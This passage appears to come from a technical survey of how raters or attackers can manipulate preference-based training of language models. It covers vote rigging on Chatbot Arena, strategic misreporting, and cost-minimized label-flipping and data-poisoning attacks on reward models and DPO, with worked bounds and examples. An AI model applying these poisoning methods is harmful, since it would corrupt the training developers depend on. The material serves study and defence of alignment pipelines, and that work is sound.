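Every vote that Huang and colleagues removed to change a Chatbot Arena ranking involved at least one of the two models that swapped places. Removing one vote between the tenth- and eleventh-place models was enough to change the top ten. Removing three of the fifth-place model's wins over the leader changed the top five. The circuit predicts this pattern for a well-connected graph, where two models outside the contested pair have nearly the same voltage.

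The two votes that decided first place were losses to much weaker models. Direct votes have the most leverage, but the effect of removing a vote also depends on how surprising its outcome was. Suppose A appears in 1,000 comparisons and B in 2,000, mostly against closely matched models. The effective resistance between them is about $0.004+0.002=0.006$. Removing a loss by A to B moves the gap by half of that, or 0.003. A vote between A and a weak model has a leverage of about 0.004. If A had a 95% chance of winning but lost, removing that loss moves the gap by 0.0038. An upset can therefore matter more than a direct loss when the model that suffered it has fewer comparisons than its rival.

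The Arena data fit this explanation. According to the match records in the appendix, GPT-4-0125-preview lost both comparisons, while its rival for first place, GPT-4-1106-preview, was in more comparisons than any other model. (The paper is inconsistent about which of the two was originally first.) Huang and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 assess the responses, and it favored the losing model both times. The votes may have been mistakes or unusual but sincere preferences.

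*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that adding a few hundred votes to about 1.7 million existing ones could improve a model's rank, even when many of the added votes didn't involve that model. This is compatible with the pattern in the removed votes, since a vote that lowers a rival involves one of the two models that swap places. Fleisig and colleagues report that raising a model two or three places usually took fewer than 2,000 added votes in a dataset of about 100,000.

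Removing a model can disrupt a ranking much more broadly. Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential model on Chatbot Arena and all its comparisons, which made up 6.2% of the total. Twenty-eight of the remaining models changed rank, one by ten places. Models with many connections tended to have the largest effect, which would make sense if they link models that voters have rarely compared directly.

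#### From leaderboards to reward models

A leaderboard ranks by score, so even a tiny change in the gap between two scores can change the order. A policy trained with a KL penalty changes smoothly with the rewards, even when two responses swap ranks. Leaderboard results are therefore weak evidence of how much a rater could gain by misreporting a comparison.

Chatbot Arena and typical reward datasets also have very different comparison graphs. According to Sun and colleagues, 130 models on Chatbot Arena shared more than 1.7 million comparisons, and each model took part in over 26,000 on average. In a typical reward dataset, each response appears only once, so the graph consists of unconnected pairs. If every response had its own reward, a label on one pair would have no influence on any other pair.

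Real reward models do carry influence from one pair to another, through shared features. The leverage formula still applies approximately, with $x_k$ as the difference between the two responses' gradients, which describe how each reward changes with the model's parameters. Min and colleagues used an approximation of this kind on a reward model built from Llama-3-8B and trained on 15,000 comparisons. But the maximum principle relies on each response having its own reward. When responses share features, a comparison of two other responses can have more leverage on the gap between A and B than a direct comparison, for instance if the other two differ in the same way but by twice as much.

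## How labels on one prompt affect others

Neural reward models compute scores from features that responses share, so a label that changes a feature's weight also changes the scores of answers to other prompts. (The examples about length, detail and politeness are original calculations, as are the pooled versions of published examples and the limit on average harm.)

To build such a model, developers often take a language model and remove its last layer, which predicts the next word. The remaining layers convert a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x,y)$, called features. A new layer then computes the reward as a weighted sum of these features, $r(x,y)=\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)$, the linear form used in the last section. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) used models with 3,072 to 5,120 features.

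Suppose the only feature is length, in hundreds of words. Raters compare a 300-word answer about travel with a 200-word one 100 times and split evenly. Switching one vote to the longer answer raises the weight on length from 0 to 0.04. If two answers to a cooking prompt differ by 300 words, the longer one's reward is now 0.12 higher, although nobody has compared them. With $\beta=1$ and a uniform reference policy, the model's probability of giving the longer answer rises from 50% to 51% on the travel prompt and to 53% on the cooking prompt.

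### Misreporting a weight

A rater can therefore gain by misreporting how much they value a feature. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this with an example involving two raters, two features and two responses. The first rater's real weights are $(1,0)$ and the second rater's are $(0,1)$, so each values only one feature. Response $a$ has features $(1/2,1/2)$ and response $b$ has $(3/4,0)$.

The example uses a method from *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024). The method records who gave each answer, estimates separate weights for each group of raters, and chooses the policy with the highest collective welfare. Here, each rater is a group and welfare is the sum of the raters' rewards. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume there is enough data to recover each rater's reported weights exactly.

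| First rater's report | Sum of both raters' weights | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | First rater's real utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$, honest | $(1,1)$ | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2, from $a$ |
| $(1,-1)$ | $(1,0)$ | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4, from $b$ |

The first rater cancels the second rater's weight on the second feature by claiming to dislike it. The method then picks $b$, which gives the second rater nothing.

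The first rater prefers $b$ to $a$, so on this pair the report only overstates the utility gap, as 3/4 instead of 1/4. On some other pairs, the same report requires the rater to reverse their true preference. If one response has 1/4 more of the first feature and 1/2 more of the second, the rater prefers it by 1/4, but the reported weights of $(1,-1)$ score it 1/4 lower.

The false weights don't have to be large. A report of $(0.45,-0.85)$ also makes $b$ win, and it is a slightly shorter vector than the honest $(1,0)$. The rater would have to more than double the weight of the feature they care about to get the same result by exaggerating that feature alone. A check for unusually strong preferences could therefore miss the more effective misreport.

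Kleine Buening and colleagues show that MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the utility of the worst-off rater, doesn't prevent this manipulation. Their example changes the second rater's weights to $(1/2,1/2)$. With honest reports, $a$ gives both raters 1/2, while $b$ gives the second rater only 3/8, so the method picks $a$. If the first rater reports $(1,-1)$, they appear to get nothing from $a$, and the method picks $b$. If the policy could mix the two responses, this false report would lead it to produce $b$ four-sevenths of the time, and the first rater's real utility would still rise from 0.50 to 0.64.

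### A feature that nobody values

A numerical example with ten raters and three features illustrates the worst case from Kleine Buening and colleagues, mentioned earlier, in which one rater overstates how much they care about a feature that nobody values. Nine raters have weights $(1,0,0)$ and the tenth has $(0,1,0)$. Response $a$ has features $(0.990,0,0)$ and response $b$ has $(0,0.1,0.995)$, so $b$ scores mostly on the third feature, which no rater values.

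If everyone is honest, $a$ scores 8.91 in total and $b$ scores 0.1. The tenth rater, who gets nothing from $a$, misreports $(0,0,9)$. This raises $b$'s score to $9\times0.995=8.96$, just above $a$'s, so the method picks $b$. The tenth rater gains 0.1, while the group's total utility falls from 8.91 to 0.1. Shrinking the useful part of $b$ brings the final total as close to zero as we like.

These totals are sums over raters. Kleine Buening and colleagues define welfare as the average, but their proof adds the utilities without dividing by the number of raters, $k$. As an average, welfare in this example falls from 0.89 to 0.01. The fraction lost is still about 99%, but the absolute loss is a tenth as large.

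This difference matters when there are many raters. Suppose the developer limits each rater's weight vector to length $B$, and no feature vector is longer than $L$. If a misreport changes the chosen response, the other raters' total loss can't exceed the misreporting rater's claimed gain, because otherwise the old response would still have the higher score. The claimed gain is at most $2BL$, so the average loss across the $k$ raters is at most $2BL/k$. So one rater can destroy nearly all the welfare only when the others' preferences are weak relative to what a single rater is allowed to claim. In the example, the tenth rater claims a preference nine times as strong as anyone else's.

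### The same examples with pooled answers

Standard training fits one set of weights to everyone's answers. Zhong and colleagues argue against this because it hides who disagrees with whom. Suppose half the population values responses A, B and C at 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 1/2 and 1. The pooled answers can't distinguish them, but separate estimates for each half can identify B as the compromise. They assume, however, that nobody answers strategically. Pooling loses information about disagreement, but it also limits each rater's influence to their share of the votes.

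In the worst-case example, suppose each of the ten raters supplies 10% of the comparisons of $a$ with $b$. If everyone answers sincerely with Bradley–Terry noise, $a$ wins 70.4% of the time. If the tenth rater instead answers according to $(0,0,9)$, they choose $b$ almost every time, but $a$ still wins 65.6%. With $\beta=1$ and a uniform reference policy, the misreport lowers the group's expected total utility by about 7% instead of 99%. If the developer deploys the response with the higher reward, the misreport does not affect the outcome.

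Pooling weakens the two-rater example less because each rater supplies half the answers. Misreporting $(1,-1)$ raises the pooled frequency of $b$ from 47.0% to 52.8%, so $b$ gets the higher reward. But the first rater would do at least as well by choosing $b$ every time, which raises the frequency to 68.9%.

Wojtowicz and colleagues give a result for pooled linear models with any number of features. It assumes that users present the model with the same mix of pairs that raters compared, and that the model chooses between the two responses with its fitted Bradley–Terry probabilities. The fitted model may predict some pairs badly, but averaged over all pairs, it gives each rater the same expected utility as a procedure that decides each pair by drawing a random label from the training data for that pair.

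Each of a rater's votes then affects their expected utility separately, in proportion to their utility gap on that pair. Voting for the response they prefer always helps the rater, even though the vote also changes scores on other prompts. Wojtowicz and colleagues conclude that a rater gains by exaggerating noisy answers, but can't gain by misreporting when everyone always names the response they prefer.

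#### When users ask about different pairs

The assumption about the mix of pairs matters a great deal. Suppose a rater values detail and politeness equally, and the raters compare responses that differ by one unit in only one of these features. But users mostly ask questions where one answer has two more units of detail and the other has one more unit of politeness. The rater prefers the more detailed answer.

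Suppose the fitted weight on detail is 0.05, the other raters are evenly split on politeness, and this rater supplies 10% of the politeness comparisons. If the rater always names the politer response, which they do prefer, politeness gets a weight of $\log(0.55/0.45)=0.20$. The detailed answer's reward is then lower by $0.20-2(0.05)=0.10$. If the rater always names the ruder response, the weight becomes $-0.20$ and the detailed answer's reward is higher by 0.30. With $\beta=1$ and a uniform reference policy, the model's probability of giving the detailed answer rises from 47% to 57%.

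So a rater can benefit from flipping a vote even when the model chooses between only two responses. The earlier proof that flipping never helps with two responses assumed that a rater's votes affect only the pair they vote on. Here the rater votes against their own preference on one set of prompts to get a better result on another.

The worthless third feature can also become dangerous again. For example, the ten raters might label training pairs that vary one feature at a time. On pairs that differ by one unit of the first feature, sincere answers give that feature a weight of 0.89. On pairs that differ only in the third feature, nine raters split evenly and the tenth always picks the response with more of it, so the pooled frequency is 0.55 and the log-odds are 0.20.

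If those pairs differ by a full unit in the third feature, its weight is 0.20, and $a$ beats $b$ by 0.88 to 0.21. If they differ by only a tenth of a unit, the weight must be 2.0 to produce the same log-odds, and $b$'s score rises to 2.0. Pooling limits the rater's effect on the frequency but not on the weight, and $b$ has far more of the third feature than the training pairs did. A developer who deploys the higher-scoring response would again lose almost all the welfare. A ridge penalty would reduce this danger, because it shrinks a weight more when the compared responses barely differ in that feature.

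### Different labels, same reward

Shared features also let raters produce the same reward model with different sets of labels. This is because the labels affect the fit only through the sum of each label times its feature difference, described in the last section.

Suppose again that length is the only feature, and a rater controls five comparisons. The longer response has 100 more words in four of them and 400 more in the fifth. Switching the first four votes from the shorter response to the longer one changes the fitted weight exactly as much as switching the fifth, so the rater can get the same reward model by switching one vote instead of four.

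Kusaka and colleagues turn this into a general method for an annotator who can change labels but not the responses. Let $N$ be the number of comparisons and $n$ the number of features. Put each comparison's feature difference in a column of a matrix $\Phi$, and let $p$ list the probabilities that raters choose the first response in each comparison. If an attack changes the honest probabilities $p_O$ to $p_A$, any other list $p$ gives the same reward model when

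$$\Phi p=\Phi p_A.$$

The attacker looks for the list of probabilities closest to $p_O$ that satisfies this equation, with every probability between 0 and 1. If distance is measured by the total change in the probabilities, this is a linear program, which standard software can solve. There are at most $n$ independent equations but $N$ probabilities to choose, so when comparisons greatly outnumber features, many lists give the same reward and the attacker can pick one that changes the probabilities little.

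They also prove bounds on the cost. Let $\delta=p_A-p_O$ be the original attack's changes. Split $\delta$ into a part that has no effect on the fitted reward and a perpendicular part, $\hat\delta$, that has all of it. Then the cheapest equivalent attack costs at least

$$\frac{\sum_k\hat\delta_k^2}{\max_k|\hat\delta_k|}.$$

For the five length comparisons, $\delta=(1,1,1,1,0)$ and $\hat\delta=(0.2,0.2,0.2,0.2,0.8)$. The lower bound is $0.8/0.8=1$, so no attack can succeed with a smaller change to the labels than the single flip. The upper bound comes from blending $\hat\delta$ with $\delta$ until every probability is between 0 and 1, and it never exceeds the size of the original change.

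Suppose an attack $\delta$ flips a tenth of the labels at random, and the features are random too. The attack's size, meaning the sum of the absolute values of its entries, is $0.1N$. On average, $\hat\delta$ keeps a fraction $n/N$ of the squared length of $\delta$, and its size is about $0.8\sqrt{0.1\,nN}$. By this rough calculation, $\hat\delta$ is smaller than $\delta$ once $N$ exceeds about $6.4n$. In experiments with synthetic data, Kusaka and colleagues found that their method could reduce the size of an attack when $N$ was at least about $5n$.

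Large preference datasets are well above that level. The version of Anthropic HH they used has 160,800 comparisons, or 31 to 52 per feature, depending on the model. A smaller dataset on social reasoning had fewer training comparisons than any of their models had features, and their method saved nothing there.

#### Why flips on the same feature add up

Redundancy determines how easily someone can produce a given reward, but some rewards cannot be produced at all. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study this in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* for DPO with policies whose logits are linear in fixed features. They prove that flipping a label shifts the gradient of the loss by $\beta$ times the feature difference, up to sign, whatever the policy's current parameters are. This matches the earlier result for linear reward models.

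To make a target policy optimal, the flipped labels must shift the gradient so that it cancels the gradient the honest data produce at that policy. If no feature vector is longer than 1, each flip shifts the gradient by at most $2\beta$, so the number of flips must be at least the length of the honest data's gradient divided by $2\beta$. This bound is most useful for ruling attacks out, because even with enough flips, the shifts might not add up to the right direction.

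Flipped labels move the model further when they concern the same features. Suppose a rater flips the labels on 100 comparisons whose feature differences have equal magnitude. The resulting shift is 100 times as large as that from a single flip if the differences all point the same way, but only ten times as large if they are all perpendicular to one another. A rater who consistently misreports about one feature, such as response length, therefore moves the model much further than one who makes the same number of unrelated misreports.

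#### Richer features

Adding features generally makes a given attack harder. Suppose the two responses in the fifth length comparison also differ by one unit of politeness, and the model has a feature for politeness. Flipping that vote now also changes the weight on politeness, so it no longer has the same effect as flipping one of the other four. The rater now needs to flip all four of the others.

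Kusaka and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose two fixed feature sets can both express the target reward, and the richer set can reproduce every pattern of reward gaps on the training pairs that the poorer one can. Then the minimum cost is at least as high with the richer set.

Richer features make it harder for a rater to change rewards across many prompts at once, but they don't protect individual prompts. With enough features, a model can fit each pair almost independently, so a rater who supplies a pair's only label largely determines its reward gap.

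#### What the theory assumes

The theorems about equivalent labels assume that the attacker can set each choice probability to any value and that the developer minimizes the expected loss under those probabilities (the population loss). In a real dataset with $m$ labels on a pair, the recorded frequency must be a multiple of $1/m$, so the attacker has to round. In the synthetic experiments with one label per pair, rounding changed the model's predicted preferences by about a tenth of the attack's total effect when the dataset was large enough.

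To replace four flips with one, a rater must also know the feature differences for those five comparisons, though not the other raters' votes. People who label text see the responses but not the thousands of numbers the model computes from them. They could still guess that a 400-word difference matters more than a 100-word difference, but an exact calculation would require access to the model.

Finally, the training pairs must vary the features in enough ways to determine the reward gap between any two responses. Kusaka and colleagues confirmed this for every language model feature matrix they used.

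### When training changes the features

Developers often train the whole network, so a label can change the features as well as their weights. Several networks may then fit the labels equally well, and which one training reaches can depend on where it starts. Kusaka and colleagues therefore ask only how many labels an attacker must change for the target reward to be one of the best-fitting solutions.

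That number can be much smaller than with fixed features, so rich features no longer guarantee any protection. In the extreme case, the network's only learned feature is the target reward itself. The $n$ equations then become one, which requires only that the label changes, each weighted by the target's reward gap on that pair, have the right sum. If the target in the earlier example rewards length and ignores politeness, a single flip on the fifth pair again works as well as four flips on the others.

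Kusaka and colleagues consider this extreme case too pessimistic an estimate of how many labels an attacker must change. A network with the required features may not exist, and even if it does, training may reach a different solution. Their lower bound is still useful to a developer, since an attacker who changes fewer labels than that can't make the target reward a best fit.

The other results also become less certain. Yang, Xu and Lai show that for policies that aren't linear in fixed features, the shift caused by a flipped label generally depends on the parameters, so it changes during training. The guarantees from Wojtowicz and colleagues hold exactly only if the developer freezes the features and trains just the last layer.

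To choose labels in practice, Kusaka and colleagues treat the features as if training would not change them. When they trained entire models on two large datasets, this still reduced the number of flips by 8% to 30%, although some of the attacks became weaker.

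## How regularization strength changes the gain

Most of the examples so far set $\beta=1$, but developers often use a much weaker KL penalty. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), a study of confident false answers, treats 0.1 as the default for DPO, and Kusaka and colleagues also trained with 0.1. (The numerical examples below are original calculations, as are the averaging result, the comparison of penalties on DPO and reward models, and the early-stopping formulas.)

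Taking logarithms of the two-response formula gives

$$\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}+\frac{\Delta}{\beta}.$$

Training adds the reward gap $\Delta$, divided by $\beta$, to the reference policy's log-odds. The same reward gap therefore shifts the log-odds ten times as much at $\beta=0.1$ as at $\beta=1$. With a uniform reference policy, the reference log-odds are zero, so $\pi(A)=\sigma(\Delta/\beta)$.

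In the earlier example, the other raters choose A over B 40% of the time, and the rater's honest frequency of choosing A is 0.7. A rater with a 10% share who always chooses A raises the pooled frequency from 0.43 to 0.46, so B keeps the higher reward. A rater with a 20% share who does the same raises it from 0.46 to 0.52, so A gets the higher reward and the rater is pivotal.

| $\beta$ | Rise in A's probability, 0.43 to 0.46 (not pivotal) | Rise in A's probability, 0.46 to 0.52 (pivotal) |
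|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.060 |
| 0.5 | 0.058 | 0.119 |
| 0.14 | 0.124 | 0.398 |
| 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.523 |
| 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.793 |
| 0.01 | almost 0 | almost 1 |

The pivotal rater gains more as $\beta$ falls. Their misreport turns a negative reward gap into a positive one, and dividing by a smaller $\beta$ pushes the probability of A toward 0 if they report sincerely and toward 1 if they misreport. The other rater's reward gap is negative whether they report sincerely or exaggerate. A moderate reduction in $\beta$ magnifies the difference between the two gaps, but a very small $\beta$ makes the model produce B almost every time in either case.

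A rater on the losing side would prefer a strong penalty, even though misreporting gains them more under a weak one. At $\beta=0.14$, exaggerating raises A's probability by 12 percentage points for the rater with the 10% share, but only to 24%. At $\beta=10$, exaggerating barely changes that probability, but the model produces A nearly half the time.

### Which pairs a weak penalty exposes

When a misreport changes the reward gap by a small amount $d\Delta$, the probability of A changes by

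$$d\pi(A)=\pi(A)\,\pi(B)\,\frac{d\Delta}{\beta}.$$

A smaller $\beta$ raises the last factor but eventually shrinks $\pi(A)\,\pi(B)$, because the model increasingly favors one response. With a uniform reference policy, the two effects balance when $|\Delta|/\beta\approx1.54$, or $\beta\approx0.65\,|\Delta|$, where the model produces the leading response about 82% of the time. In the example with the 10% share, $|\Delta|$ averages about 0.22 over the course of the misreport, so the gain peaks near $\beta=0.14$.

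By the same rule, $\beta=0.1$ is the most favorable value for small misreports on a pair split about 54–46, but it gives raters little influence on more lopsided pairs. Changing one vote in 100 toward the less popular response raises that response's probability by 9.9 percentage points on an evenly split pair, 0.9 points on a 60–40 pair, and almost nothing on a 90–10 pair. The vote changes the reward gap most on the 90–10 pair, but there the model already produces the more popular response almost every time.

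A rater who doesn't know how the others voted has to average over these cases. Suppose the misreport raises $P$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$, and every value of $P$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. As $P$ goes from 0 to 1, so does the model's probability of producing A, whatever $\beta$ and the reference policy are. The average slope is therefore 1, so the misreport raises the probability of A by about $\varepsilon$ on average. A weak penalty concentrates the effect on close pairs without changing this average.

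Weaker regularization does help a rater who can tell which pairs are close. If the rater knows only that $P$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, the average rise with a uniform reference policy is $0.1\varepsilon$ at $\beta=10$, $\varepsilon$ at $\beta=1$ and $4.8\varepsilon$ at $\beta=0.1$.

Kusaka and colleagues invert this relationship to find the rewards that would produce the policy an attacker wants. The required change in the reward gap is $\beta$ times the desired change in the log-odds. To raise A's probability from 50% to 60% with a uniform reference policy, an attacker has to change about one vote in 100 at $\beta=0.1$, ten at $\beta=1$, and 48 at $\beta=10$.

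### When the reference policy favors one response

A reference policy that favors B makes the same misreports less effective. One that favors A can make them more or less effective, depending on $\beta$.

| Reference probability of A | 0.43 to 0.46, $\beta=1$ | 0.43 to 0.46, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.46 to 0.52, $\beta=1$ | 0.46 to 0.52, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.038 | 0.310 |
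| 50% | 0.030 | 0.111 | 0.060 | 0.523 |
| 80% | 0.022 | 0.253 | 0.039 | 0.453 |

*Rise in the probability of A when the pooled frequency changes as shown.*

Votes have the most effect when the reference policy and the raters favor opposite responses by about the same amount, which puts the model close to 50–50. With a reference probability of 80% for A and $\beta=0.1$, the reference contributes log-odds of 1.39 in favor of A. At a pooled frequency of 0.46, the raters contribute 1.60 in favor of B. These nearly cancel, so a rater who isn't pivotal gains more than twice as much as with a uniform reference.

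Weaker regularization still always increases a pivotal rater's gain. The reference policy adds the same constant to the log-odds before and after the misreport, so a smaller $\beta$ moves the two results further apart. But the misreport can change which response has the higher reward without changing which one the model usually produces. If the reference policy produces A 20% of the time, a pooled frequency of 0.52 makes A the more common response only when $\beta$ is below 0.058.

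More extreme reference policies give nearly complete protection at ordinary values of $\beta$. If the reference policy splits the pair 99.9% to 0.1% in favor of B, the pivotal misreport raises A's probability by 0.2 percentage points at $\beta=0.1$, instead of 52. Such splits may be common, since Xiao and colleagues found that randomly drawn responses often had very unequal reference probabilities. Developers lose this protection when they collect comparisons between responses that the model is about equally likely to produce.

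### Burying under weaker and stronger penalties

With two responses, $\beta$ changes how much a rater gains from exaggerating but never makes exaggeration harmful. With three responses, whether a rater gains from flipping a comparison can depend on $\beta$.

In the first example of burying, the rater values A, B and C at 1, $u$ and 0, and falsely reports that C is better than B. This puts A ahead of B but also makes C more common. At $\beta=1$ the rater gains only if $u$ is below 0.28. The threshold rises to 0.62 at $\beta=0.5$ and almost to 1 at $\beta=0.1$, because the model then hardly ever produces C, and nearly all the probability that B loses goes to A. With a stronger penalty the threshold falls to 0.09 at $\beta=2$. At $\beta=10$ the rater never gains from the false report, because it makes A slightly less common too.

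A weak penalty also makes a mistake worse for the rater. In the example where the same flip makes C win, with $\beta=0.01$, the flip changes a model that almost always produces B into one that produces C about 93% of the time.

### A penalty on the size of the parameters

The KL penalty applies to the model's probabilities. Developers can also penalize the distance between the trained parameters $\theta$ and the reference model's parameters $\theta_\mu$ by adding $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_\mu\|^2$ to the DPO loss. Some papers call both $\beta$ and $\lambda$ regularization parameters, but they affect misreports very differently.

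Yang and colleagues analyze DPO with both penalties in their paper on choosing which labels to flip. They conclude that a smaller $\beta$ makes flips weaker, because each flip shifts the gradient in proportion to $\beta$. This seems to contradict the rule that a smaller $\beta$ magnifies a misreport.

The contradiction disappears once we include the curvature of the loss, which determines how far the parameters must move to cancel a given shift in the gradient. The data's contribution to the curvature grows with $\beta^2$. Suppose every comparison differs by one unit of a single feature, and let $h$ be the sum of $p_k(1-p_k)$ over all comparisons, with $p_k$ the fitted probability as before. Flipping one label then moves the parameter by roughly

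$$\frac{\beta}{\beta^2h+\lambda}.$$

Without a parameter penalty, this equals $1/(\beta h)$, so halving $\beta$ doubles the effect. If $\lambda$ is much larger than $\beta^2h$, the formula is close to $\beta/\lambda$, so halving $\beta$ roughly halves the effect. The effect is largest at $\beta=\sqrt{\lambda/h}$.

With 100 evenly split comparisons, $h=25$. The table gives the change in the model's log-odds from one flipped label.

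| $\beta$ | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 0.400 | 0.080 |
| 0.01 | 4.000 | 0.010 |

The lower bound from Yang and colleagues on the number of flips has $\beta$ in its denominator, so a smaller $\beta$ raises it if the honest data's gradient at the target policy stays fixed. But that gradient also changes with $\beta$. To raise the model's log-odds in the example from 0 to 1, which takes A from 50% to 73%, the number of labels an attacker must flip is

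$$100\left[\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12\right]+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}.$$

With $\lambda=0$, the attack requires 23.1 flips at $\beta=1$ and 2.5 at $\beta=0.1$, so weaker KL regularization reduces the number of flips needed. With $\lambda=1$, it requires 24.1 flips at $\beta=1$ and 12.5 at $\beta=0.1$. At $\beta=0.01$ it would require more than 100, but there are only 50 votes for B, so no set of flips can succeed.

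Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, prove a guarantee with the same structure for a version of DPO that discards the comparisons whose flips could matter most. They show that the distance between parameters trained on attacked data and those trained on clean data is at most a gradient error divided by a curvature. The error is proportional to $\beta$, and the curvature contains a factor of $\beta^2$. Because the curvature can be very small, they also study versions with a parameter penalty. The penalty limits how far an attack can move the model, but it also moves the model away from the one that clean data would produce without a penalty.

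#### Why the same λ is stronger in DPO

A developer who trains a separate reward model can put the penalty on the reward weights $\omega$ instead. One flipped label then changes the reward by about $1/(h+\lambda)$, and the policy's log-odds by about $1/[\beta(h+\lambda)]$. Lowering $\beta$ increases the change in log-odds, however large $\lambda$ is.

If both methods use the same features, the trained policy's parameters satisfy $\omega=\beta(\theta-\theta_\mu)$. Substituting this into the DPO penalty gives

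$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_\mu\|^2=\frac{\lambda}{2\beta^2}\|\omega\|^2.$$

A penalty of $\lambda$ in DPO has the same effect as a penalty of $\lambda/\beta^2$ on a reward model. At $\beta=0.1$, a DPO penalty of 1 matches a reward-model penalty of 100. DPO and reward modeling give raters the same incentives when neither has a parameter penalty, but not when a developer uses the same $\lambda$ in both.

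### Adding comparisons instead of changing them

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) counts how many comparisons an attacker must add to make training produce a chosen policy, within some tolerance. The attacker knows the training setup and can create pairs of responses with any desired feature difference, which gives them much more power than someone who only labels pairs.

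If the original dataset is empty, the added comparisons only have to overcome the parameter penalty. A comparison whose winner has a fitted reward advantage of $x$ contributes $x/(1+e^x)$ toward this. The same function gave the gain from exaggerating, and its maximum is about 0.28. This leads to the following bounds, leaving out rounding and the tolerance:

- With a reward model, $\lambda\|\omega^\dagger\|^2/0.28$ comparisons are enough, where $\omega^\dagger$ is a set of reward weights that makes the target policy optimal.
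- With DPO, $\lambda\|\theta^\dagger-\theta_\mu\|^2/0.28$ comparisons are enough, where $\theta^\dagger$ are the target policy's parameters. A lower bound of the same form shows that the attacker can't do much better.

The DPO bounds don't contain $\beta$, because an attacker who writes the responses can make up for a small $\beta$ with larger feature differences. A rater who can only flip existing labels cannot do this, so $\beta$ appears in the bound from Yang and colleagues.

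Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes harder to attack, relative to a reward model, as the target moves further from the reference policy. Part of this advantage comes from using the same $\lambda$ for both methods. Suppose both methods use the same features, $\lambda=1$, and the target's parameters are a distance of 2 from the reference policy's. After rounding, the DPO bound is 16 comparisons for any $\beta$, while the reward model's bound is 15 at $\beta=1$ but only one at $\beta=0.1$. If the developer used $\lambda/\beta^2$ for the reward model, the difference would disappear apart from rounding.

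The bounds are less informative when the attacker adds to an existing dataset of $\bar n$ comparisons. For both methods, the number that Nika and colleagues prove to be sufficient grows roughly in proportion to $\bar n$, but an attacker might manage with far fewer. Their lower bound for DPO is

$$\frac{\lambda}{0.28}\,\|\theta^\dagger-\theta_\mu\|^2-\bar n,$$

again without rounding and the tolerance. When the first term is smaller than $\bar n$, the bound is negative and says nothing. With $\lambda=1$ and the 160,800 comparisons in the version of Anthropic HH that Kusaka and colleagues used, the target's parameters would have to be about 212 units from the reference before the bound ruled anything out.

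Nika and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but expect attackers' targets to be far from the reference in practice. The limitation also affects their direct comparison of the methods, which divides the DPO lower bound by the upper bound for a reward model. A ratio above 1 shows that DPO is harder to attack, but a ratio below 1 is inconclusive, and is likely when the existing dataset is large.

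### Pairs on which every vote agrees

A strong KL penalty normally limits what a rater can gain, but not when every comparison of a pair favors the same response. Suppose there are 100 comparisons, the reference policy is uniform and $\beta=10$. If A wins 99 comparisons, the model produces A 61% of the time. If A wins all 100, the best-fitting reward gap is infinite, and the model always produces A. This holds for any finite $\beta$, because the gap divided by $\beta$ is still infinite.

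Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace this failure to the log-odds, which rise without limit as the frequency approaches 100%. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to the reward gap as going from 50% to 91%. The KL penalty therefore has less effect as agreement grows.

Sampling noise makes the problem worse. If people choose A 80% of the time, five independent labels will all favor A about a third of the time. Most pairs get only one label, so they always appear unanimous.

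A rater can still gain a lot from exaggerating under strong regularization if doing so makes the votes unanimous. Suppose 90 votes from other people all favor A, and the rater's ten sincere votes would split 7–3 for A. Then 97% of all votes favor A, and at $\beta=10$ the model produces A 59% of the time. If the rater always chooses A, the estimated reward gap becomes infinite and fully trained DPO produces A 100% of the time. This is a gain of 41 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for the earlier pivotal misreport under the same penalty. A single dissenting vote for B would make the estimate finite again.

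This problem is less severe in practice when developers train a reward model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that developers usually regularize the reward model, so it underfits unanimous data and its rewards stay finite. The KL penalty can then keep the policy close to the reference policy. Developers who use DPO skip the reward model and lose that protection, unless they add another safeguard.

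Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested DPO on three responses with one comparison per pair, in which A beat both B and C, and B beat C. DPO learned to always produce A at every $\beta$ they tried. DPO also drives the probability of a response that never wins to zero, even if that response appeared only once. Such responses must be common in any dataset that is small compared with the number of possible responses.

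### Identity preference optimization

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose replacing the log-odds with the frequency itself. Their method, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximizes how often the model's responses beat those from a fixed distribution $\mu$, minus the usual KL penalty. For each comparison, let

$$g=\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)},$$

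where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser. IPO minimizes the average of $(g-\tfrac{1}{2\beta})^2$.

On a pair where A wins a fraction $P$ of the votes, those votes pull the change in A's log-odds toward $1/(2\beta)$ and the rest pull it toward $-1/(2\beta)$. The squared error is smallest at the average of the targets, so

$$\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}+\frac{P-1/2}{\beta}.$$

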